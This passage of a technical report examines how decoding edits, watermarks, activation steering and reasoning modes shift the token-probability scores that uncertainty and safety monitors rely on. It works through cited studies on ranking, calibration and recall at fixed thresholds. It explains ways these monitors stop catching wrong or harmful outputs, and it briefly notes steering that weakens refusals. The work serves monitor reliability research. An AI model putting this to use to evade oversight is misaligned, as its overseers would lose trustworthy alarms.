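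The added terms also change the ranking. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the output is a string of five binary digits. If the string starts with 0, anything may follow, but if it starts with 1, every later digit must be 1. Suppose the model gives all strings equal probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17. But a mask removes nothing at the first digit, so half of the outputs start with 1 and are forced to be 11111. That string therefore gets a probability of 1/2, while each of the other sixteen gets 1/32. A monitor that reads the processed values would give 11111 by far the highest confidence score, although the model gave it the same probability as every other string.

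Forced tokens can also raise an answer's average log-probability. Suppose a JSON answer has nine formatting tokens that the grammar fully determines and one answer token with a processed probability of 0.46. Each forced token has a log-probability of zero, so the average is −0.78/10, or −0.08, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.93. The answer would count as very confident under a threshold set on ordinary prose.

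Using a mask to enforce an output format can also make the answers less accurate. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B was right 76.0% of the time with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the JSON format, and 47.6% when a mask also enforced it. Across the six models that Reddy and colleagues tested, adding the mask to the same prompt lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 points. The loss was smaller when the model first wrote a draft without the mask and then produced the structured answer with the draft in its context. On the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, for example, the masked model answered 27 with a probability of 0.46, while the version with a draft gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1.

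### Contrasting models and layers

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's logits from a large model's, in order to favour what the large model has learned and the small one has not. In the version tested by Hashimoto and colleagues, whose study the next part covers, the edited logit is

$$z'(v) = (1-\beta)\,z_{\text{large}}(v) - \beta\,z_{\text{small}}(v), \qquad q(v) \propto \frac{p_{\text{large}}(v)^{1-\beta}}{p_{\text{small}}(v)^{\beta}}.$$

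A separate rule first removes tokens whose probability under the large model is too low. If the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the processed probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, so the second token becomes more likely than the first.

DoLa needs only one model. It compares the final layer's prediction with one computed from an earlier layer, which it chooses at each step as the one whose prediction differs most from the final one. In its standard form, again after removing unlikely tokens, the result is

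$$q(v) \propto \frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_{\text{early}}(v)}.$$

The idea is that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. If the final layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the early layer gave them 0.2 and 0.8, the ratios of final to early probability are 4 and 0.25, which normalize to 0.94 and 0.06. Entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats, although the final layer's prediction is the same.

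Contrastive edits are still in use on newer models. Luo and Chen's own method runs a small model twice on the large model's reasoning, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. It then adds the difference to the large model's logits:

$$z'(v) = z_{\text{large}}(v) + 5\left(z_{\text{brief}}(v) - z_{\text{verbose}}(v)\right).$$

The experiments used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which raises the ratio of the small model's two probabilities to the power 5/0.6, or about 8.3. A token that is 1.25 times as likely under the brief instruction therefore gains a factor of about 6 in the processed distribution. The method shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning by 31% and changed overall accuracy by less than a point, so processed scores could shift a lot while accuracy barely changes.

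### Measured effects on uncertainty scores

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) is the broadest comparison of decoding methods and uncertainty scores. Its main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-RLHF and Zephyr-7B-β. They answered 17,210 TriviaQA questions, summarized 11,334 news articles (XSum), translated 2,998 German sentences into English (WMT19) and completed 164 programming problems (HumanEval).

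The researchers used nine methods, none of which involves random sampling:

- greedy search, which always takes the most probable token
- beam search and diverse beam search, which keep several partial answers in play
- contrastive search, which picks a probable token that is not too similar to the preceding text
- contrastive decoding
- two versions of Frustratingly Simple Decoding (FSD), which penalizes continuations that would repeat the text so far
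- DoLa
- SLED, which adjusts the final logits using information from earlier layers

Contrastive search is unrelated to contrastive decoding, despite the name. It changes which token the model writes but leaves the probabilities alone.

They computed two scores for each answer, the negative log-likelihood of the whole sequence and the mean token entropy. To test the ranking, they used the prediction-rejection ratio. One rejects the answers in order of uncertainty, most uncertain first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve, $A_{\text{score}}$, is then compared with the area for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

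$$\text{PRR} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 100 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and negative scores are worse than random. The paper's printed formula for the ratio omits the random term, but its negative results make sense only if that term is included. Neither the ratio nor AUROC involves a threshold, but only the ratio works with graded quality, such as how closely an answer's wording overlaps with a reference (ROUGE-L).

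The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA.

| Method | PRR, sequence probability | Mean negative log-likelihood | PRR, entropy | Mean entropy | Answer quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 62.97 | 8.43 | 49.13 | 0.13 | 11.36 |
| Contrastive search | 63.73 | 17.42 | 51.95 | 0.13 | 10.45 |
| DoLa | 61.15 | 6.32 | 49.23 | 0.05 | 11.60 |
| Contrastive decoding | 15.97 | 62.97 | 24.95 | 0.25 | 5.03 |
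| SLED | −12.68 | −1,720.95 | 7.80 | not reported | 10.91 |

DoLa cut the mean entropy from 0.13 to 0.05, while the entropy score's ratio stayed at 49. The score still ranked answers as well as before, but an alarm threshold set before the change would no longer work. Suppose the operator had set the threshold at an entropy of 0.20 under greedy search. If DoLa shrank every answer's entropy in proportion to the average, only answers that used to score above 0.52 would still trigger the alarm. Hashimoto and colleagues published averages, not alarm counts, so the exact loss of recall is unknown.

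The other two models showed a similar pattern on TriviaQA. Entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.41 for Llama3-8B-RLHF and from 0.44 to 0.26 for Zephyr, while the ratio fell by less than two points for both. However, DoLa worsened the ranking when Llama-2-7B-Chat translated text, lowering the entropy score's ratio from 25 to 17, with translation quality measured by COMET.

Contrastive decoding hurt the score much more on the same quiz, cutting the sequence-probability ratio from 62.97 to 15.97. A new threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change how the score ranks the answers. (The value 62.97 also appears in the paper as contrastive decoding's mean negative log-likelihood, perhaps by coincidence.) Answer quality also fell by more than half, so the score was applied to a different and worse set of answers. The result does not separate the effect of these worse answers from the effect of contrastive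 decoding on the score itself.

The heavy weight on the small model in this test ($\beta = 0.7$) may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, $\beta$ was only 0.1, and the ratio still fell from 67.56 to −21.87.

### Negative values that cannot be likelihoods

SLED's average negative log-likelihoods for Llama-2-7B-Chat ranged from −1,721 on TriviaQA to −4,219 on HumanEval. These values cannot have come from normalized token probabilities, because the log of a normalized probability is never above zero, so no sum or average of negative log-likelihoods can be below zero. The most likely cause is that the code added up edited logits without first applying softmax.

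SLED's ratio of −12.68 is therefore weak evidence of how SLED affects a properly computed score. Diverse beam search's average negative log-likelihoods also call for caution, since they were between 1,175 and 2,604, compared with 6 to 35 for greedy search. Their sign is valid, but they may include the penalty that keeps the method's partial answers different from one another. A monitor can catch errors like SLED's by checking that no incoming log-probability is above zero.

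### When edits improve the ranking

Some edits made the scores more useful. In translation with Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive decoding raised the entropy score's ratio from 31 to 58 when quality was measured with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, and from 25 to 62 with COMET. But the translations got worse, with BLEU falling from 17.4 to 12.0 and COMET from 66.6 to 57.1. The ratio may have risen partly because the edit produced failures that were easy to recognize. With Llama3-8B-RLHF and a different small model, the sequence-probability score's ratio fell from 82 to −57 with COMET, so the improvement depends on the pair of models.

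Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average, and suggest that less repetition makes the model less overconfident. The gains are small, with sequence probability's average ratio rising from 23.6 to 24.0 for Llama3-8B-RLHF and from 30.5 to 31.4 for Zephyr. The paper's printed averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat do not match its individual results, which put greedy search slightly ahead, at 24.6 against 24.5.

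Further training also changed which method worked best. Beam search did best in more of the comparisons when Llama3-8B had been trained only on example answers than after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A threshold and decoding method chosen for one version of a model may therefore not suit the next version.

The formulas apply to any model that uses softmax, but the effects will not necessarily be the same size in other models. Contrastive decoding helped one 7B model and hurt an 8B model on the same translations. The study's additional models, which have up to 14B parameters, are also from older generations, and the study did not test reasoning models or safety classifiers. Its results are good evidence that ranking and thresholds can fail separately, but they are not a reliable basis for predicting how much a current system's alarm rate would change.

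More recent evidence also weakens the case for using layer contrasts at all. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 configurations on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and none produced a meaningful net gain. In one Mistral-7B configuration, the edit corrected none of the errors and made 1% of the correct answers wrong. At the worst setting for an 8B Qwen model, only 1% of the correct answers stayed correct.

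### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets software identify AI-generated text. One widely studied method, KGW, uses a secret key to select part of the vocabulary at each step and adds a constant to the logits of those tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and only one is in the selected part, adding a constant of 2 changes their probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12. Processed confidence rises even though the preference for that token comes from the key and is unrelated to the question.

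In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how each of six watermarks affected answers to questions about facts stated in a supplied passage. Each test compared 1,000 pairs of answers, with and without the watermark. They tuned each watermark so that a detector would find 90% of watermarked texts with 1% false positives. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 12.9 points with KGW but only 2.7 points with a version of SynthID, a watermark that works through the sampling procedure.

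KGW also raised perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so that average rose from 0.37 to 2.56. If the watermarked model's own raw probabilities behave similarly, a frozen threshold on this score would produce far more alarms. Some of those alarms would be correct, because more answers were wrong, but a 12.9-point loss of accuracy seems too small to justify a shift of 2.2 nats per token.

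The researchers also separated the direct effect of the edit from its indirect effect through earlier text. When they stopped the watermark from changing tokens that carry facts, and retuned it to be equally detectable, KGW's accuracy loss fell from 12.9 to 2.4 points. The remaining loss grew with answer length, as earlier watermarked words led the model away from the passage. The researchers did not test whether uncertainty scores still rank the answers correctly.

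*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found that watermarking had no significant effect on Llama models' benchmark results, and that the differences were smaller for larger models. Watermark strength may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since KGW lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points in Ye and colleagues' test at a strength where the detector found half of the texts.

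Watermarking can make a model's answers more or less harmful, depending on the model. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that the KGW watermark made some models produce more unsafe answers, with up to 200 more in the economic harm category. Phi-3-Mini produced fewer unsafe answers under the same conditions, and the paper attributes such apparent improvements to models refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Switching on the same watermark could therefore raise a safety monitor's alarm rate for one model and lower it for another, even if the monitor scores every text correctly.

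## What changes when the model is steered?

Logit edits act on the finished output of the network. Steering acts earlier, on the computation that produces the logits. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds something to it, and the model computes the logits from the version that leaves the last layer. To steer the model, an engineer adds a further list of numbers at one of the layers:

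$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model in the opposite direction.

Engineers usually make the steering vector from contrasting examples. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) collected 500 texts that express a trait such as joy and 500 that do not. They ran both sets through the model and averaged each set's hidden states at one layer. The vector is the first set's average minus the second's. Features common to both sets largely cancel, so the difference should mostly represent the trait.

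### At the last layer, a fixed logit bias

The model turns the last hidden state into logits by multiplying it by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If one ignores a normalisation step just before this, steering at the last layer gives

$$z' = W(h + \alpha v) = z + \alpha W v.$$

The term $\alpha Wv$ does not depend on the prompt or the text so far. It adds a fixed amount to each token's logit at every step, so it works like a logit bias on the whole vocabulary.

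In the three-token example (logits of 2, 1 and 0), suppose $Wv$ is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 2 for "maybe".

| Strength | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.83 |

A monitor that flags entropy above 1 would flag the model at steering strength 1 but not at 2, where the model's preference has reversed. As the strength increases, the probability of "no" rises and then falls, because a token gains probability only while its entry in $Wv$ is above the average for the current distribution, and that average rises with the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified model, and observed it in experiments on real models.

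Real models rescale the hidden state before multiplying it by $W$, so the bias is only approximately fixed. Rescaling also means that as the steering strength grows, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector. In that limit, every prompt gives the same entropy, and an entropy monitor's AUROC is 0.5.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a last-layer steering vector to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its largest effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three-quarters of the accuracy gain. The vector was applied at every step, but like any logit bias, it had little effect where the favoured token was improbable.

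### At earlier layers, an effect that depends on the input

A steering vector added at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the logits. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the vector's effect on the output distribution then depends on the hidden state and the later computation.

Sinii and colleagues measured how much a steering vector's effect varies across tokens. At each layer, they used cosine similarity to compare the change in each token's hidden state with the average change. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the Qwen model, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added. It then declined over several layers, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the end. The changes therefore keep a common direction but differ between tokens.

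Steering can change how a monitor ranks requests if it shifts their scores by different amounts. Suppose a safety classifier gives two requests log-odds of 0.5 and 0.3 for "unsafe". A steering vector at the last layer that adds 1 to both preserves their order, and an operator can subtract the 1. If a vector at an earlier layer adds 0.2 to the first and 1.0 to the second, the log-odds become 0.7 and 1.3, and the order reverses. Subtracting the same number from both would not restore the original scores. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs.

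### Raw log-probabilities already contain the steering

Steering happens before vLLM records its "raw" values, so raw and processed values both describe the steered model. In the table above, a server in raw mode would return −0.41 for "maybe" at a steering strength of 2, not the unsteered model's −2.41.

Steering can change which tokens the model draws without changing their average log-probability under the steered model. At a strength of 2, that average is −0.83, the same as before steering, but the unsteered model gives the same tokens an average of −1.98.

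To get an unsteered reading, the monitor needs a second forward pass without the steering vector, run on the text that the steered model wrote. This is a form of teacher forcing. The second pass needs its own cache. Transformers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, and in the original run, the layers after the steering point computed theirs from steered hidden states. Switching the vector off for one step of that run would reuse those results, so the reading would still be partly steered.

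If the text is the same, the two passes can in principle share the layers before the steering point, because the vector has no effect there. If the vector enters about halfway up the network, the second pass would have to repeat about half of the layers. Steering after the last layer doesn't change the cache, so the monitor only has to multiply the original hidden state by $W$ again.

A monitor that scores finished answers can run the second pass once over the whole text, which is much faster than generating it. A monitor that has to stop an answer midway needs both the steered and unsteered next-token distributions at every token. Some steering systems already compute both. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes one that picks the largest steering strength that keeps the divergence between the two distributions below a limit. A monitor could log both with little extra computation. But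 in such a system the strength can vary from token to token, so the meaning of the steered score can change even when the steering vector is fixed.

Some methods steer the model to raise its confidence score. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculate which change to the activations would raise a confidence score, and move the activations in that direction during generation. They report fewer false answers on a range of reasoning tasks. But if a monitor used the same score, the method could also raise it for answers that remained wrong, and a fixed threshold would then miss more of them.

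*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) describes a steering method that reads the model's activations but does not change them, so the name "steering" can mislead. A small trained network predicts the error in each multiple-choice option's probability, and the method uses that prediction to correct the probabilities. This halved calibration error on average across three 7B models. The correction comes after the model computes its probabilities, so raw log-probabilities would not include it.

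### What steering does to the score of a fixed text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested how steering changes the score when the text stays the same. They measured the average negative log-probability that steered models gave to a million tokens of web text. The average rose whether they steered towards a trait or away from it, and levelled off at high strengths. Their theory predicts a rise proportional to $\alpha^2$ at low strengths, so doubling a weak vector's strength should roughly quadruple the rise.

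A monitor that scores supplied text by this average would therefore tend to raise more alarms on a steered model. The prediction is less clear for answers the steered model writes itself, because the model tends to choose tokens the vector favours. In the three-token example, the average went from 0.83 to 1.10 and back to 0.83. The web-text test also had no good and bad cases to separate, so it doesn't measure ranking.

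### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that steering changes the probabilities of a model's answers. Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions by writing a number from 1 to 4 to choose an answer, or 5 to abstain. The researchers fitted a temperature on separate questions to improve calibration, then used the probability of each number as the model's confidence in that option.

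To build the vector, they used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the contrast would reflect confidence instead of correctness. For each question, they subtracted the confidence in abstaining from the confidence in the best answer. They then chose 25 questions where this difference was large and 25 where it was small, and balanced the two groups so that no answer number dominated. Average confidence was 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second.

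The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the activations' usual size, multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The steered figures are averages over vectors at layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. Between those extremes, wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions, mainly because the model answered many more questions.

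The probabilities shifted along with the behaviour. Before steering, the best answer had an average confidence of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. Steering towards high confidence raised the first figure and lowered the second, and steering towards low confidence did the reverse. In a linear fit, the gap between them changed by 0.11 per unit of steering strength, or about 0.44 from one extreme to the other.

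Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect on abstention to this shift in confidence. Some of that connection is built into the design, because the model always wrote the most probable number and so abstained whenever 5, the option to abstain, had the highest probability. The 67% figure is therefore weaker evidence about how the model makes decisions than it first appears, but the result shows that a vector can greatly change token probabilities.

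A monitor that flags low-confidence answers could fail badly under this kind of steering. Pushing the model towards high confidence raises the scores and produces more wrong answers, so a monitor with a fixed threshold could flag fewer answers as errors became more common. The study did not test this. Its main results also omit calibration error and AUROC for the steered probabilities, so it is unclear how well those probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones.

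Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had already steered uncertainty in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*. They studied an agent that repeatedly chose between two buttons with random rewards. It tended to settle on one button too soon, even when both were equally good. Raising the temperature hardly changed this before the output became unusable, but a steering vector made the choices more varied. This was an early sign that randomness in a model's tokens can be separate from uncertainty about its decisions.

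### Stated confidence is a different number

A model can also state its confidence in its answer as text, for example by writing "90". This stated confidence can differ from the token probabilities. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested without steering, the correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, used steering to make stated confidence more accurate. Two 3B models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers identified ten components in each model that pushed the rating up after a wrong answer. To get a steering direction, they compared the components' outputs when the conversation contained the model's wrong answer and when it contained the correct one. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction while the model wrote its rating.

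The table gives the expected calibration error of the stated confidence. The fourth column shows the lowest error between strengths of 0.3 and 0.8.

| Model and dataset | Unsteered | α = 0.3 | Lowest error | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 (α = 0.5) | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.020 (α = 0.6) | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.103 (α = 0.6) | 0.201 |
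| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.088 (α = 0.6) | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.188 (α = 0.6) | 0.217 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.074 (α = 0.8) | 0.074 |

In most cases, calibration was best at a moderate steering strength and worsened at higher strengths. A low calibration error does not show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would also have almost no calibration error. Something like this may have happened to Llama on PopQA. When the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score, which also reflects how well the ratings separate the answers, worsened from 0.146 to 0.161.

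The direction also seems largely unrelated to whether an answer is true. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with a different, plausible wrong answer lowered the model's internal preference for high ratings almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues also compared steering with Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a curve from its stated confidence to observed accuracy. Platt scaling had the lower calibration error in all four comparisons, but it needed labelled examples.

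Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, instead chose a separate steering strength for each question. On TriviaQA, their steering vector changed Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 48.1 to 17.8 at a strength of −0.75 and to 87.7 at 0.75. They then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations how often it would get a question right, and picked the strength that should bring its stated confidence to that level.

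On the MATH benchmark, this cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures use the average of 50 ratings per question, so they do not show how accurate a single rating would be.

Neither study measured both stated confidence and the answer's token probability under steering. The only logits Zhao and colleagues examined were those of the numbers in the rating. Miao and Ungar reported the answer's token probability only as an unsteered baseline, with calibration errors of 0.684 to 0.750.

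Both methods apply the vector only while the model states its confidence, not while it answers. The answer's token probabilities therefore stay the same, even if the rating falls from 90 to 40. A monitor that used the answer's log-probability would not benefit from the improvement, and one that used the rating would need a new threshold.

If the steering vector is also active while the model answers, it can change the answer. When Miao and Ungar had the model rate its confidence and solve the problem in one steered response, larger changes in the rating came with larger drops in accuracy.

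### Side effects on unrelated behaviour

An operator may steer a model for a purpose unrelated to confidence or safety, such as making its answers more thorough. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how often steering one behaviour changes others. They defined 67 behaviours, including explanation depth, refusal and admitting uncertainty, and used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. A separate model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

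Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

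The side effects were often asymmetric. On the same model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. This makes it hard to check a vector for safety by comparing it with others. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict these opposite effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation, and a low similarity to the refusal vector did not indicate that refusals would stay the same.

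Steering for one purpose can therefore move an unrelated score, at least when the score is a rating of the text. Like verdict scores, the ratings depend on the judge's probabilities, since each is an average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gave them. But Ong and colleagues did not use an alarm threshold or record the steered model's own token probabilities.

Their results suggest one way steering could change a generation score. The side effects mainly involved a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Qiao and colleagues' detector gave far more false alarms on long answers than on short ones, so a steering vector that makes answers longer could cause more false alarms without making the model less accurate.

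### The missing test on a steered model

None of these studies ran a token-probability safety monitor on a steered model and counted its alarms at a frozen threshold. The closest work seems to be *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), which examines whether frozen probes on a model's activations remain reliable after the model changes. Its results cannot replace the missing test because steering doesn't change the model's weights, and the probes use activations rather than token probabilities.

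The shifts in probability, stated confidence and judged behaviour are measurements, and the claims about monitors are inferred from them and from how transformers compute. Mathematically, raw log-probabilities must include the effect of steering, but how far a particular vector would move a false-positive rate has to be tested.

As with temperature, a useful experiment would apply the old threshold first to a fixed set of labelled answers, with and without the steering vector, and then to new answers from the steered model. For a safety monitor, the prompts would need to include harmful requests, because steering can also change how often the model refuses them. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering towards harmless compliance, or towards a particular output style, weakened refusals.

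## What happens when the safety classifier itself reasons before it answers?

A safety classifier, like the model it monitors, has inference settings, which can include a reasoning mode. In this mode, the classifier writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its label. The monitor still computes the score from the logits of "safe" and "unsafe", but it now takes them after the chain of thought.

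### What the label's probability means after an argument

The usual score is the two-label probability from the first section, for which the monitor must read the two logits at the position where the label belongs. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a classifier that writes two line breaks before its label. The labels had almost no probability at the first position, so reading the logits there gave a block rate of zero for a classifier that blocks almost everything. The researchers now report the label mass for every run and treat a value well below 1 as a formatting error.

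When the classifier reasons first, its label comes much later in the output. *Reasoning's Razor* lets the model finish reasoning, appends the start of a JSON field called "classification", and reads the logits for the next token. With reasoning off, it appends the same text directly after the prompt. In both modes, the two labels then account for nearly all the next-token probability.

The formula for the score is the same in both modes, but reasoning changes what the probability is conditioned on. Without reasoning, the score is $p(\text{unsafe} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the conversation. With reasoning, it is $p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the reasoning chain. If the chain ends with "this request asks for help with a burglary", the label that follows is almost certain to be "unsafe", even if the score without reasoning would have been near 0.5.

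The chance that a whole reasoning run ends in "unsafe" is an average over all the chains the classifier might write:

$$P_{\text{run}}(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r).$$

Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of reasoning that a request is harmful and scoring it 0.99, and a 30% chance of reasoning that it is harmless and scoring it 0.01. The average score is about 0.70, but a monitor that runs the reasoning once records either 0.99 or 0.01. The label's probability no longer reflects the classifier's uncertainty, because that uncertainty affects which chain of reasoning it generates.

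Reasoning also makes the raw verdict score depend on the classifier's sampling settings. A classifier that answers immediately computes its label logits before it samples any tokens, so temperature and truncation cannot affect their raw values. A reasoning classifier first samples hundreds of tokens, and its temperature, penalties and length limit can all change the reasoning and therefore the raw score.

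### Higher accuracy, lower recall

*Reasoning's Razor* compared the two modes on judging whether a prompt or response is unsafe, using nine test sets, and on detecting answers that a supplied document does not support, using six. Eight of the models had no special training for either task. Three of those eight reason by default, and the researchers turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a public collection of safety examples with written reasoning, and tested two existing models trained to detect unsupported answers.

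The table gives weighted averages for the safety task, in percent. Accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5. For recall, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each mode that kept false positives at or below 1%.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall, reasoning | Recall, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
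| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning lowered average recall for all nine models, though by only about two points for two of them. It raised accuracy for seven models and lowered it for DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning.

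The fine-tuned classifier's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was lower with reasoning on all nine test sets. On XSTest, which includes harmless material that looks alarming, it caught 97.4% of harmful responses at a threshold of 0.5, with a false-positive rate of 17.9%. When the researchers limited the false-positive rate to 5%, it caught 2.6% of harmful responses, and at 1% it caught none.

AUROC doesn't always reflect this loss. When QwQ-32B checked answers against documents, reasoning raised its AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921 but cut its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 51.8% to 39.2%. The AUROC gain came from parts of the ranking that a strict threshold never uses. But on CovidQA, a set of medical questions, reasoning raised the same model's recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. Its false-positive rate on that set was only 2.4% even at a threshold of 0.5, so a strict threshold had few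 confident false alarms to exclude.

These recall figures apply when the operator chooses a new threshold for each mode. Keeping the old threshold could be worse. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving the threshold within that range would change few decisions. At 0.5, its false-positive rate was 15.3%. If an operator had set a threshold of 0.85 to get 1% false positives on direct answers, then switched reasoning on, false alarms could rise from 1,000 a day to about 15,000, assuming the benchmark rates held for the 100,000 harmless requests in the opening example. The study did not test keeping the same threshold across modes. The real increase may be smaller because benchmarks contain more difficult cases than ordinary traffic.

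### How confidence grows along the chain

To find out where the extreme scores come from, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each token, appended the "classification" field and read the score. In one example, a harmless message started with an unsafe probability of 9% and reached 99% as the reasoning went on. They averaged the scores over all the false positives for several models, and the average climbed steadily towards certainty as the reasoning progressed.

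Part of that climb is a selection effect. A false positive is by definition a harmless text that ends above 0.5, so any that started low must have risen. Selection does not explain why the scores end near 1 instead of 0.6, which matters more for a monitor. The selected cases also exclude the harmless texts that reasoning cleared. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63, leaving 453. Reasoning can therefore remove most false alarms at the default threshold and still make the remaining ones harder to separate from real cases.

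Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, argues instead that the classifier's verdict is settled before it writes its chain of thought. Na trained a simple probe to read the verdict from a reasoning classifier's hidden state at the end of the chain. The probe gave nearly the same answer when applied to the hidden state at an early token. Writing a new chain changed the majority verdict for only about 5% of inputs.

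Both accounts can be true of different inputs. Most texts in a benchmark are probably clear enough for the verdict to be fixed at the start, whereas false positives are a minority in which an argument can more easily change the verdict. A score can also rise from 0.6 to 0.99 without any change of verdict, which is enough to make a strict threshold unreliable.

### A classifier with almost no intermediate scores

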